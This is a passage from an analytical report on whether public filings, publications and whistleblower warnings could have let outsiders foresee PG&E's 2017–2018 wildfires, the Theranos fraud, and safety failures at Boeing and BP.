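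## What Pacific Gas and Electric's public filings showed before the 2017 and 2018 fires

Because regulators set its prices, PG&E had to put far more on the public record than BP did. By November 2018, that record included its pipeline disaster, its criminal conviction and the fires its lines had started the year before. A search of federal filings would also have turned up a delayed project on the line that was about to start the Camp Fire, though that project probably would not have replaced the hook that broke.

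| Date | Public record | Equipment concerned |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | A PG&E pipeline explodes in San Bruno, killing eight people | Gas pipelines |
| January 2012 | State-commissioned auditors report that PG&E spent pipeline safety money on other things | Gas pipelines |
| December 2012 | PG&E tells the state that Northern California needs no fire-prevention plan | Power lines |
| From 2013 | PG&E describes planned work on the Caribou-Palermo line in federal filings | The line that later started the Camp Fire |
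| April 2015 | The state imposes a record penalty over San Bruno | Gas pipelines |
| September 2015 | The Butte Fire burns about 70,000 acres | A local power line and a tree |
| August 2016 | A federal jury convicts PG&E of six felonies | Gas pipelines |
| October 2017 | Fires burn across the wine country | Mostly local power lines and trees |

### Pipeline money that PG&E spent elsewhere

After the San Bruno explosion, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, commissioned an audit of PG&E's gas business. The auditors found that over about 15 years the company had collected more than $100 million from customers for gas safety and operations and spent it on other things. This was better evidence than a high dividend because customers had paid for safety work that PG&E then didn't do, though all of that work was on gas pipes.

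The $1.6 billion penalty of April 2015 was the largest the CPUC had ever imposed. It included $850 million for pipeline work that PG&E could not charge to customers, and the company was still seeking a tax ruling on part of that sum almost two years later, according to PG&E's *Advice 3805-G* (2017). In January 2017 a judge put PG&E on probation for five years. This was most useful to outsiders after the fires, when Judge Alsup used the probation to make the company answer questions in public.

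The San Bruno explosion may have weakened the oversight of power lines. From 2008 to 2018, the CPUC had no specialist in wildfire prevention. In *Deflect, Delay, Defer*, an investigation for the PBS series *Frontline*, former employees said that the CPUC also had too few enforcement officers and that investigations into other utility disasters distracted it (Worth, Pinchin and Sullivan, 2020).

### What PG&E told the state about wildfires

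In 2008, a year after power lines started a destructive fire near San Diego, the CPUC began writing new fire-safety rules for utilities. PG&E opposed many of them in public filings. In 2010 it called a proposal that it report every fire its equipment started an "unnecessary cost," and the CPUC did not require such reports until 2014. PG&E also argued for years that strong winds in Northern California mostly came with winter storms, so it should not have to meet the same standards as utilities in the south.

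The CPUC required utilities in northern California to compare past winds with the strength of their lines and to write a fire-prevention plan if necessary (CPUC 2013). A plan was necessary if gusts during dangerous fire weather had at least a 3 percent chance, over 50 years, of putting more stress on the equipment than the rules allowed. In *Advice 4167-E* (2012), PG&E calculated the chance at 0.016 percent and concluded that it did not need a plan, but it attached a summary of its existing precautions. The CPUC approved the filing in 2013 over the protests of Joseph Mitchell, a physicist from San Diego County who had spent years pressing for stricter rules.

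An outsider could have spotted the weakness in this calculation. PG&E had worked out how often wind would overload equipment in good condition, but not how often a tree would fall on a line or a worn part would break. Most of the fires PG&E started in October 2017 began with trees or branches, and the Camp Fire began with a worn hook.

The Butte Fire was the best published warning of what happened in 2017. Despite its name, it burned in Amador and Calaveras counties, well south of Paradise. It killed two people, and state investigators concluded that PG&E equipment had started it. It was also a wind-driven fire in Northern California, the kind PG&E had told the CPUC not to worry about. In 2016 the company still said that conditions in its territory were "very different" from those in Southern California.

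PG&E's resistance to new rules was a weaker warning sign because other utilities behaved similarly. Southern California Edison, the other very large utility, usually took PG&E's side. San Diego Gas & Electric was more willing to accept new rules, but only after its own equipment had started major fires. The CPUC had also written that the south faced the greatest risk. Mark Ferron, a CPUC commissioner from 2011 to 2014, told Worth and colleagues that he would have given PG&E nine out of ten for obstructiveness, but he said this after the fires, when it was easier to remember PG&E as the worst.

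Some of PG&E's public statements were misleading. Reclosers automatically restore power after a fault, which can start a fire if the line has fallen onto dry grass. At a state senate hearing in 2015, Southern California utilities said they had policies to address this risk, and a PG&E executive said his company's was "very similar." PG&E had no formal policy, but this did not come out until two years later, after a recloser had sent power back into a fallen line during the October 2017 fires.

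### How a rate case leaves a trail

Every few years a utility files a rate case, in which it forecasts what each part of its work will cost and asks regulators to let it collect that much from customers. Consumer groups can challenge the forecasts, and the regulators decide how much to allow. The utility can usually move money between programs afterward, but in the next rate case its opponents can compare what it did with what customers paid for.

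PG&E filed one of these cases in November 2012 for prices starting in 2014. The resulting decision, CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Pacific Gas and Electric Company's General Rate Case Revenue Requirement* (2014), runs to hundreds of pages, with separate sections on replacing poles, trimming trees, washing insulators and fitting new manhole covers. A reader could have followed a program from proposal to funding and then checked whether PG&E had carried it out. But a utility may leave work that customers funded undone for reasons other than neglect, such as slow permits or changed priorities.

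The warning signs for the Camp Fire were harder to find. The state decides what PG&E can charge for the local lines that run to homes and businesses, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reviews the costs of high-voltage transmission lines in a separate rate case. Someone who read only the state case would have missed the Caribou-Palermo line.

### Would the delayed project have replaced the hook?

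PG&E's Caribou-Palermo line went into service in 1921 and runs 56 miles down the Feather River Canyon, from a hydroelectric plant in Plumas National Forest to a substation. Federal filings show that PG&E had been planning to replace parts of the line since at least 2013, according to Banerjee and Groom (2019) of Reuters. In 2017 the company said it would spend $30.3 million the following year to fix places where the wires hung too close to the ground. It had postponed the work repeatedly. PG&E last planned to start in June 2018 but never did, according to SFist (2019), a San Francisco news site.

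These filings were obtainable before the fire. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on them in February 2019, after consumer advocates and the victims' lawyers gave it the records. That July, it reported that PG&E had known 49 of the line's towers needed to be replaced entirely.

Judge Alsup ordered PG&E to respond. The company said it had planned to replace 60 towers because their old designs made it hard to raise the wires to meet a 2010 federal directive on ground clearance. The tower that failed was not one of the 60, and PG&E told the judge the delayed work "had nothing to do with the Camp Fire," according to NBC Bay Area's *PG&E Disputes WSJ Report It Delayed Upgrades on Aging Lines*. It blamed the delay on engineering, operational and permitting problems, and said crews would not have been looking for worn parts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E rebuts WSJ story that linked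 power line upgrade delays to Camp fire* (2019).

PG&E was under criminal investigation at the time and had reason to play down the project's connection to the fire. But it had already described the project as a matter of ground clearance in 2017, before the fire, so its account is probably right. If so, finishing the project on time would still have left the hook in place.

It seems doubtful that crews working on neighboring towers would have noticed similar wear and looked for more, because a crew had already worked on the tower that failed. PG&E ordered a new connector for that tower, a different part from the hook, in 2009. Workers installed it in June 2016, and the company still did not detect the worn hook, according to the CPUC's *Settlement Agreement*, which sets out facts that PG&E and the regulator's staff accepted.

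Delays of this kind were also common. By PG&E's account in 2019, it still had to raise the wires at 1,500 of the 11,500 places where regulators considered them too low. An outsider who found the Caribou-Palermo project in 2017 would have had little reason to worry about it more than about other delayed projects.

In December 2012 a winter storm brought down five towers on the same line. The following July, PG&E told the state in *Advice 4256-E* (2013) that it would build six new towers and correct one low span about eight miles away. This appears to have been a separate job to repair storm damage, and the letter did not mention hooks. But after the Camp Fire, ABC30's *PG&E planned in 2013 to fix power line* (2019) presented it as the safety work that PG&E had put off.

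### What investigators found only after the fire

The evidence that pointed to the hook was internal to PG&E, and some of it did not exist before the fire. PG&E's records did not show the hook's age. FBI metallurgists later found that its wear was consistent with having hung there for the line's full 97 years, according to *PG&E knew old power line parts had 'severe wear'*, an investigation by the Sacramento television station ABC10.

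Nobody had climbed the tower to inspect it in at least 17 years, according to Claims Journal. State investigators concluded that a climber would have found the worn hook and that replacing it in time could have prevented the fire. They also thought PG&E's rules should have triggered a climb because older parts of the same tower already showed wear, NBC Bay Area reported.

Outsiders could have learned part of this. The fire precautions PG&E sent to the state in 2012 included detailed inspections of most steel transmission towers every five years. But only someone who knew that inspectors usually viewed the towers from the ground through binoculars would have seen the problem. The inspectors told prosecutors in Butte County, where Paradise is, that they could not have seen this kind of wear without climbing.

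The prosecutors found that PG&E had once sent people up the towers at regular intervals but later changed its policy so that they climbed only when something prompted a closer look. It had also tightened inspection budgets and tied supervisors' bonuses to staying within them. BP put similar cost pressure on Texas City, and outsiders could not see it in either case. PG&E admitted the link to bonuses and said it had ended the practice. It denied the prosecutors' broader claim that its policy was to run parts until they failed.

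PG&E's most specific recent warning came from another old line, near Oakland. Seven months before the Camp Fire, crews there found that steel plates that hold up the hooks were badly worn. The worst was 62 percent worn through, and the company's manual called for immediate repair at 50 percent. PG&E's laboratory assumed that the plates would never crack and calculated that they had at least 25 years left. Six days after the laboratory finished its report, PG&E ordered crews to climb the Caribou-Palermo towers. The company did not tell ABC10 whether the two were connected. The crews had climbed about 80 towers by November 5, but not the one that failed three days later.

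Even full access to PG&E's inspection records might not have revealed the danger. After the fire, the engineering consultancy Exponent compared the Caribou-Palermo line with similar lines. Before November 2018, PG&E had inspected it about as often as the others and found urgent problems at about the same rate. Once crews began using drones and climbing every tower, they found at least three times as many badly worn fittings per tower on the lines in the Feather River Canyon as on any line elsewhere. The line had looked normal in the earlier records because inspectors had missed the wear.

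Trees started many of the 2017 fires. PG&E's inspectors had repeatedly checked the areas where those trees stood. But in the previous five years, they had marked for trimming only one of the trees for which the state later found a violation, according to the California Public Utilities Commission.

PG&E had been reporting fires to the state since 2014. Its equipment started 1,552 fires from 2014 to 2017, about one a day, and transmission lines started only seven of them. Someone with these figures would have worried about local lines and trees. They would have been right about the October 2017 fires, but a transmission line started the Camp Fire thirteen months later.

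State investigators later found 33 violations in connection with the 2017 fires and 12 in connection with the Camp Fire, and the penalties came to $2.137 billion, according to the CPUC's *Decision Approving Proposed Settlement Agreement with Modifications*. Most of that was past and future spending related to the fires that PG&E could not recover from customers. The CPUC suspended the only fine, of $200 million. After the Camp Fire, CPUC auditors found 900 late repairs on PG&E's transmission equipment in the area, including two critical ones that were more than 600 days overdue, as Van Derbeken reported in *Critical Repairs on PG&E System Near Camp Fire 632 Days Late*.

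### Drought, wind and the Tubbs Fire

Years of drought had dried out California's forests, and beetles had killed many of the weakened trees. This was public knowledge. In June 2014 the CPUC ordered all the utilities it regulated to take steps to make fires around their equipment less likely. The drought was a good reason to expect worse fires across much of the state, but outsiders could not tell from it which company would start them.

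PG&E has since pointed to heat, dryness and record winds. Alsup had little patience with this defense and told PG&E's lawyers that climate change "doesn't start the wildfire." The wind was not exceptional where the Camp Fire began. PG&E's nearest weather station recorded an average speed of about 10 miles an hour that morning, with gusts of 36. Exponent thought that long periods of fairly strong wind in the canyon had helped wear out the fittings over many years. The weather explains why the fire spread so fast and killed so many people much better than it explains why the fire started.

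The Tubbs Fire burned in the same weather as the other October 2017 fires, but private equipment started it, and state regulators found no violations by PG&E, according to the CPUC's *Incident Investigation Report* (2019). It should therefore not count as evidence that any warning sign about the company predicted fires. Until those findings came out, a prediction of a deadly PG&E fire would have seemed correct for all of that month's fire deaths instead of half.

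### PG&E's maintenance record since 2018

After the Camp Fire, PG&E began inspecting its lines in the most dangerous areas every year by drone, helicopter or climbing. It also cut off power to more than a million customers during windstorms in October 2019. But that month one of its transmission lines started the Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 structures and injured four people, according to the CPUC's *Incident Investigation Report* (2021).

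The Zogg Fire killed four people in September 2020, and state investigators again found violations, according to the CPUC's *Incident Investigation Report* (2022). PG&E admitted to Alsup that its crews might have marked for removal the tree that caused the fire and never gone back to cut it down. The company has asked to charge its customers for costs from the Kincade Fire and the 2021 Dixie Fire, arguing that it acted prudently and that factors outside its control made both fires spread.

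The Mosquito Fire burned 76,788 acres and destroyed 78 structures in September 2022, according to the CPUC's *Incident Investigation Report* (2025). According to the CPUC, PG&E agreed in 2026 to a $22 million penalty that includes up to $1 million for an outside review of the team that rates the urgency of transmission line problems. PG&E had presented that team as one of its improvements after the Camp Fire.

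PG&E has also continued to defer maintenance. Investigators of another fire, the Old Fire, found four nearby work orders that the company had not completed by the legal deadline. The CPUC found that PG&E had pushed repairs well past their due dates by using a program for reassessing such orders in the field. As with the Camp Fire, investigators found the late repairs by checking work orders after the fire.

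## What outsiders could and could not check about Theranos

The warning sign at Theranos was the absence of the evidence that normally supports a medical test. PG&E had to file hundreds of pages about its poles and trees, but Theranos had no similar duty to file. An outsider who wanted to know whether its blood tests worked would have found magazine profiles, a menu of tests and some patents.

### What Theranos claimed and how it could have proved it

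In September 2013, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos's devices automated more than 1,000 laboratory tests and needed only microscopic amounts of blood. In June 2014, *Fortune* wrote that the company offered more than 200 tests without a syringe and bought no analyzers from other manufacturers.

The SEC (2018) quoted both articles in its complaint against Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, and described how the laboratory actually ran its tests. Theranos never used its newest machine, the miniLab, on patients' samples, and an older model performed at most 12 types of test. Staff ran another 50 to 60 on commercial analyzers modified to take finger-prick samples. They ran the other 100 or more on unmodified equipment or sent them to outside laboratories. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022.

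The most direct way to show that a new blood test works is to draw blood from the same people, run it on both the new device and a standard analyzer, and publish the differences in a peer-reviewed journal. Manufacturers that sell tests to other laboratories also need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually one test at a time. Once a test is in use, laboratories check it through proficiency testing, in which an outside organization sends many laboratories the same samples and compares their results. A company can do all this without revealing much about how its machine works. Holmes said Theranos was secretive to protect itself from competitors, but that was a poor reason to publish no comparisons.

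### Doubts in print by mid-2015

The lack of peer-reviewed evidence for Theranos's technology was public knowledge eight months before Carreyrou's first article. *Stealth research* (Ioannidis, 2015), a commentary in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, listed seven newspapers, magazines and websites that had covered the company, but found no account of it in the peer-reviewed literature. A search of PubMed, an index of medical papers, turned up two articles by Theranos employees, neither of them about the company's technology. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, later told The Stanford Daily that Theranos's lawyers had pressed him to soften his criticism because the company was obtaining FDA approval.

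That May, Eleftherios Diamandis, head of clinical biochemistry at a Toronto hospital, complained that nobody independent had evaluated the system. He also examined claims he could check without the company's data. Most laboratories already delivered results within one or two hours and could run 10 to 100 tests on a single ordinary tube of blood, according to Medical Xpress' *Is Theranos procedure a healthcare industry revolution or a marketing phenomenon?* (2015). Theranos's advantages in speed and blood volume were therefore smaller than its publicity suggested.

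In *Evaluating and using innovative technologies*, Plebani, the editor of the journal that published Diamandis's article, noted that Theranos's menu of tests included obsolete tests and incorrect terminology, which suggests that few laboratory specialists had worked on it. He also quoted the president of the American Association for Clinical Chemistry, who said of Theranos that "there is nothing to really look at, to read, to react to."

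These scientists had shown that outsiders could not tell whether the tests were accurate, but not that the tests were wrong. That was reason enough for a patient to go to another laboratory, which could do the same tests on blood drawn with a needle. An investor needed to know whether the missing data were good or bad, and could not learn that from the articles.

### Directors, investors and one cleared test

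Theranos's board was full of former cabinet secretaries, senators and military commanders, and had no expert in blood testing. Dark Daily (2015), a news service for laboratory managers, reported in September that some pathologists knew of no published statement by anyone trained in laboratory medicine who worked with the company. Holmes's reputation still impressed people in medicine. According to The BMJ, a medical school invited her to join its Board of Fellows, which met on the day Carreyrou's first article appeared.

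Theranos's investors included the venture capital firm DFJ, the media owner Rupert Murdoch and Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, according to Oman Observer's *Theranos and its founder settle US fraud charges*. Few investors who specialized in health took part. Robert Nelsen of ARCH Venture Partners, which invests in biotechnology, said his firm was among the first to turn Theranos down, partly because the company would not show ARCH its work. He told MedCity News' *What's behind sky-high valuations of biopharma startups* (2019) that he preferred start-ups to hide their work from the public for as long as they could, provided they showed investors everything they needed.

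Nelsen was speaking after the collapse. Venture firms seldom announce which companies they have rejected, so an outsider in 2014 could have found out who had invested in Theranos but not who had declined to. Specialists might have missed the fraud anyway. Jonathan Silverstein, who runs the health investment firm OrbiMed, told MedCity News that most people in the industry "take everyone at their word."

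In July 2015 the FDA cleared Theranos's test for herpes simplex 1. The company then cited the clearance as support for its device in general, according to Skeptoid (2016), a blog. The clearance was real evidence, but it covered only one of the more than 200 tests Theranos offered.

### Why nobody had to approve the other tests

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies and inspects American laboratories. The FDA reviews tests, but by long-standing policy it did not require clearance for laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses only on its own premises. Theranos argued that its tests qualified because it was not selling its machines.

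Anyone who followed the subject could have known that the FDA generally did not review tests that a laboratory developed and ran itself, because in October 2014 the agency published draft guidance that would have applied its standards to them. But honest laboratories relied on the same policy, so the lack of FDA clearance did not set Theranos apart.

The FDA had privately rejected the company's argument. In late 2013 and throughout 2014, its officials told Holmes and Balwani that Theranos needed clearance even if it sold no machines. According to the SEC, the two agreed to submit all of their technology for review, then told investors that they were seeking approval voluntarily. Investors could have learned a good deal from the FDA's letters, but the letters were not public.

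### How Walgreens failed to find out

Walgreens had far better access than Ioannidis or Diamandis. The SEC's complaint refers only to a national pharmacy chain, but the Portland Press Herald reported that Theranos's centers were in Walgreens stores. The chain signed a contract in July 2010, after Holmes and Balwani said their analyzer could do about 90 percent of the tests done by a large central laboratory.

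Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter. According to Carreyrou's 2018 book, Theranos refused to let Hunter see its laboratory, and Holmes rejected his proposal to compare the company's results for 50 patients with a hospital's. Theranos never published this kind of comparison, which is the ordinary proof that a test works, and Walgreens went ahead without it.

In 2011 Walgreens executives asked whether the machines needed FDA approval before going into stores. The two companies agreed that Theranos would test samples in its own laboratories until it had approval, which kept the machines out of Walgreens's sight. In the summer of 2013, Walgreens executives gave blood in a room where Theranos had set out its own devices, but Theranos staff secretly ran some of the tests on modified commercial analyzers. At the end of that year, Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million fee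 early.

Walgreens and its customers could see that Theranos was drawing some people's blood from a vein in Walgreens stores, which contradicted its claim that it needed no syringe. In August 2014, a senior Walgreens executive told Balwani that the share of customers having finger pricks would have to rise before the chain would expand the service. But a prospective investor who visited a store as a test could have been misled. According to the SEC, when investors brought in a doctor's order, Holmes had employees remove any tests that Theranos could not do from a finger prick.

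Outsiders could also have bought the same tests from Theranos and a conventional laboratory and compared the results. The first independent comparison of this kind, published in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* in March 2016, found that Theranos reported values outside the normal range more often than conventional laboratories did. The researchers needed volunteers and money for the tests, but not permission from Theranos.

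### What federal inspectors found

CMS inspected Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, in late 2015, partly in response to a complaint. By then two former employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, had taken their concerns outside the company. *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter from CMS to Theranos, listed serious failures in hematology (the testing of blood cells and clotting), in the laboratory's analytic systems, and among its director, supervisor and testing staff. CMS judged that the hematology failures put patients in "immediate jeopardy," meaning they had caused serious harm or were likely to.

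Theranos had no written quality-control procedure for its own device, the Edison, until May 2014, eight months after it began testing customers. In October 2014, 29 percent of the Edison's quality-control checks fell outside Theranos's own acceptable range, according to Fortune (2016). One hormone test failed 87 percent of its checks in February 2015, according to Managed Care's *Federal Report*. These figures were internal until 2016, when they gave outsiders their first evidence of how well the device worked.

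The most serious finding concerned hematology. The Edison could perform only immunochemistry, which detects substances with antibodies, so the laboratory must have been doing its hematology on other manufacturers' machines. CMS also found that four of the laboratory's five results for troponin, a marker of heart attacks, were unacceptable in one round of proficiency testing in 2014. Those results came from a Siemens analyzer, so Theranos was running even standard equipment badly.

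Failures like these were rare. Only 95 of the more than 17,000 laboratories CMS had surveyed, about 0.5 percent, were deficient in hematology, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*. The inspection was therefore much stronger evidence against Theranos than the missing papers, but it came too late to be a warning. Walgreens ended the partnership in June 2016, and in July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes for two years from running a laboratory, according to The Next Web (2016).

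### How many health start-ups publish little

Ioannidis wanted to know whether Theranos was an exception. In 2019 he and two colleagues published a study of 47 health start-ups that had reached valuations of $1 billion or more. They searched PubMed for papers each company had coauthored and classed those with at least 50 citations as highly cited, a threshold Ioannidis conceded was arbitrary. The table combines figures from MedCity News' *Health unicorns' valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds* (2019) and Healthcare Dive.

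| | Still private | Sold or listed on a stock exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 18 | 29 |
| Papers | 425 | 413 |
| Highly cited papers | 34 | 47 |
| Companies with no highly cited paper | 10 | 12 |

Just under half of the digital health unicorns in one study had no highly cited paper, and at least eight had published nothing. Ten had no highly cited scientist among their leaders or directors. Muoio's *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data* reports that the study found no significant link between a company's valuation and its publications.

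These numbers put a rough limit on how strongly a thin publication record suggested fraud. If every fraudulent start-up lacks a highly cited paper and the 47 companies are typical of honest ones, lacking such a paper is about twice as common among frauds as among honest companies. Publishing nothing is at most about six times as common. If one highly valued health start-up in 50 were a fraud, a likelihood ratio of six would raise the chance that a company with no papers was a fraud from 2 to about 11 percent. An investor should ask such a company for data, but would usually be wrong to call it a fraud.

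Judging individual companies by their publications can lead to errors in both directions. Enobia had published nothing when a larger company bought it in 2011, and the FDA later approved its drug for a rare bone disease. Acerta Pharma had a highly cited paper, but the company turned out to have fabricated early data for its leukemia drug, according to The Stanford Daily. *'Stealth' corporate innovation* (Mastellos, Blom and colleagues, 2019) examined 17 companies developing drugs that act on one part of the immune system, and found that the most highly valued tended to publish least. Yet InflaRx, which had published several papers on its main drug, lost more than 90 percent of its value when a trial failed.

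Some investors objected that many of the companies in the 2019 study were closer to technology than biology. An insurer such as Oscar Health or a booking service such as Zocdoc has little laboratory science to publish, so a lack of papers means less there than at a blood-testing company. Drug start-ups are a poor match for Theranos too, because they must show the FDA trial results before they can sell anything. Theranos was already selling tests to patients without published comparisons or, in nearly every case, FDA clearance. Selling tests this way is probably rarer than publishing little, and so a better warning sign, but the study did not measure how common it was.

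### Deadlines, cash and deception

Theranos was under some of the same pressures as BP and Boeing. It nearly ran out of money in 2009, until Balwani guaranteed a line of credit, and in late 2013 it had only enough cash for a few months. In July 2013, Holmes and Balwani told engineers to modify commercial analyzers because the miniLab was not ready for the Walgreens launch that September. Investors could not see the cash shortage, but the public could see that the service was expanding slowly. Almost two years after Theranos announced a deal covering Walgreens's 8,300 pharmacies, the service was still mostly confined to California and Arizona. New services often fall behind schedule, so this was weak evidence of anything worse.

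Pressure helps explain why Theranos launched without a working machine, but not what its managers told investors afterward. Balwani had laboratory staff use code names for the commercial analyzers so that other employees would not know about them. In October 2014 he gave investors revenue projections of $120 million to $140 million for that year, while telling potential insurers that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Actual revenue for the year was little more than $100,000.

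Outsiders would have learned more about BP or PG&E by seeing more of what managers there were reading. Theranos gave its investors a binder that included flattering articles for which Holmes had given interviews. The investors needed results from someone the company did not control.

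## Employee warnings and whom they reached

Theranos employees had seen test results that investors had not, and two of them wrote to regulators. People at Boeing, BP and PG&E also warned of danger before the disasters there. Most of them told a manager first, and outsiders usually learned of the warnings only afterward.

| Who warned, and when | Subject | First recipients | When the public learned |
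|---|---|---|---|
| BP workers in Alaska, before 2006 | Corroding pipelines | BP managers | Partly before the 2006 spill |
| A PG&E engineer, 2007 | The line that later started the Camp Fire | PG&E | 2020 |
| Kenneth Abbott, 2009 | Missing engineering documents for BP's Atlantis platform | BP's ombudsman, then federal officials | By mid-2010 |
| Tyler Shultz, 2014 | Theranos's handling of proficiency tests | New York State and Elizabeth Holmes | October 2015 |
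| Curtis Ewbank, by 2015 | False sensor data on the 737 | Boeing managers | October 2019 |
| Erika Cheung, 2015 | Theranos's laboratory | The federal laboratory regulator | After the October 2015 exposé |
| John Barnett, by 2017 | Faulty work on the 787 | Boeing managers | April 2019 |
| Ed Pierson, 2018 | Exhausted workers at the 737 factory | The head of the 737 program | December 2019 |

### Pierson and the Renton factory

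Ed Pierson, a retired Navy captain, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the 737 MAX. On June 9, 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 program. Boeing was raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52, and 38 unfinished airplanes stood outside the factory. Pierson wrote that the workforce was exhausted and that people were bypassing established procedures under schedule pressure. He said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane and recommended stopping the line until workers caught up.

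Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but the two men did not meet for five weeks. Pierson told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organization. Pierson retired early that August. Both of the aircraft that later crashed appear to have been built shortly after he raised his concerns.

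After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, and a company lawyer called him. On February 19, 2019, he wrote to every board member, asking them to pass his concerns to accident investigators and regulators. None replied, and the second crash came less than three weeks later. The public did not hear from Pierson until that December. But outsiders could have known the substance of his warning, because The Seattle Times had published other workers' accounts of the same disorder in September 2018, seven weeks before the first crash.

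Pierson warned about production quality and did not know about MCAS. A perfectly assembled MAX would still have had software that relied on one sensor. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air flight was a replacement that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated, not a part installed at Renton.

Pierson's lawyers at Constantine Cannon argue that the MAX's problems went well beyond software. It is fair to ask why an airplane less than three months old needed a replacement sensor. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), Pierson also counted 13 other safety incidents on new MAX aircraft, 11 of them between the two crashes. But he gave no comparable count for other new airliners, so we can't tell whether 13 is a lot.

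Pierson's warning fits a later accident much better than it fits the 2018 and 2019 crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Renton had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died. Someone who avoided the MAX because of his email would have been right about the factory, but would have escaped the two earlier crashes for a reason unrelated to their cause.

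### Warnings about the sensors

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who worked on cockpit alerts, raised a concern that was closer to what failed. He wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a system for checking sensor readings, but managers rejected it. Boeing's 787 already had the system. An internal Boeing document from March 2014 recommended it for the 737, the only Boeing model that could not replace false air data on a pilot's display with correct data. An industry panel had found that false data contributed to five of 18 cases in which crews lost control.

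Ewbank left Boeing in 2015 in protest. He told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that his manager had argued against his changes by saying that people had to die before Boeing would change things. It is uncertain how much the system would have helped. The House investigators thought it might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed. Ewbank went further and said its underlying checks were designed to stop other systems from using false readings.

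Ewbank's formal complaint came too late to be a warning, because he began writing it after the Lion Air crash and submitted it to Boeing on April 29, 2019, seven weeks after the second crash. In it he called MCAS's reliance on one sensor a serious design flaw, which was common knowledge by then. His earlier arguments for synthetic airspeed deserve more credit because he made them before anyone had died, but they concerned false data in general rather than MCAS.

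Joe Jacobsen, a safety engineer at the FAA, objected to MCAS itself. He had no part in certifying it and learned how it worked after the Lion Air crash. Within days he told three FAA managers that relying on a single sensor was a serious flaw. He believes six to eight of the agency's experienced engineers would have spotted the problem if they had seen the design. The public learned of his objection in 2021, after he retired.

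### The wrong Boeing airplane

John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina until 2017, told his managers that metal shavings were collecting near wiring for the flight controls, where they could cause a short circuit. He filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA in January 2017, and *The New York Times* published his account in April 2019, a month after the second MAX crash. The FAA had also found shavings in 787s and told Boeing to remove them before delivery.

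Martin Bickeboeller, a senior Boeing engineer, complained in 2009 that parts of the 787's wings and fuselage did not meet the company's or the FAA's requirements. Boeing took him off the program before the FAA approved the plane's production in 2011. He complained to the FAA in 2014, and the agency confirmed his claims about Boeing's control of its suppliers. In 2021, defects from some of the same suppliers contributed to a halt in 787 deliveries.

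Both men had good evidence about the 787, and an outsider who knew of it might reasonably have trusted Boeing less. But that evidence would have given a passenger more reason to avoid the 787 than the MAX. The Senate report, by the committee's Democratic staff, relied on seven people who had contacted the committee, so it cannot show how often Boeing engineers raised similar concerns that proved unfounded. The same limitation affects all these accounts.

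### BP's workers in Alaska and Texas City

Workers at BP's Prudhoe Bay oil field in Alaska complained for years that the company was doing too little about corrosion. Charles Hamel, a former oil broker, passed many of their complaints to regulators and reporters. In 2004 a law firm working for BP reported that the manager in charge of corrosion monitoring had discouraged people from raising concerns. Corrosion caused the March 2006 spill, and some of the complaints about it were public beforehand. They were a much less specific warning about the Macondo well, which blew out four years later.

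At Texas City, by contrast, workers' fears of a catastrophe reached only BP, through the Telos survey.

### The alarm about Atlantis

Kenneth Abbott was a contractor who managed engineering documents for Atlantis, a BP deepwater production platform in the Gulf of Mexico. BP hired him in August 2008 and dismissed him six months later. He found that almost 90 percent of more than 7,000 drawings and documents for the underwater equipment had no recorded engineering approval. His predecessor had warned colleagues that incomplete drawings could cause "catastrophic Operator errors." Managers vetoed one plan to fix the problem because it would cost $2 million, according to *Statement of Kenneth W. Abbott* (2010), his testimony to Congress.

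Abbott complained to BP's ombudsman and then to the Interior Department's inspector general. In April 2009 he sued BP under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The suit was under seal, so outsiders could not read it at first. In February 2010, two months before the Macondo blowout, members of Congress asked the offshore regulator to investigate. The appeals court that ruled on the case dated Abbott's testimony to June 2009, but his written statement is dated June 17, 2010, and discusses the blowout.

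The Interior Department reported in March 2011 that his main allegations were unfounded, though it criticized how BP organized and labeled its documents. In August 2014 a federal judge ruled for BP in the lawsuit, which had grown to $256 billion, Insurance Journal reported. An appeals court upheld the decision in *Abbott v. BP Exploration & Production* (Haynes, 2017). The government had investigated the platform and let it keep operating. The court considered this strong evidence that any breach of the paperwork rules had not mattered to the government's decisions, so it did not need to decide whether every drawing was in order.

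Abbott was probably right that the paperwork was in disorder. He said BP's ombudsman had confirmed that documents were missing. Three structural engineers on the Interior Department's team disagreed with the team's report. None of the 135 drawings they reviewed of the platform's moorings and foundations had a professional engineer's stamp or a label saying it showed the equipment as built, according to *Plaintiffs' Motion to Reconsider Based on Newly Discovered Evidence* (Food & Water Watch, 2014). Other officials thought the rules did not require such a label. The department's inspector general did not substantiate a charge that the investigation had been flawed, and did not resolve the disagreement over the rules.

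None of this showed that Atlantis was about to fail, and it has had no disaster like Macondo. An outsider who read about Abbott's complaint in early 2010 and predicted a BP disaster in the Gulf would have been right within weeks, but mostly by luck. The Macondo blowout began with bad cement in a new well that BP was drilling with another company's rig. Abbott saw parallels with Atlantis, such as a crew that did not understand its safety equipment, but he was relying on news reports about the accident.

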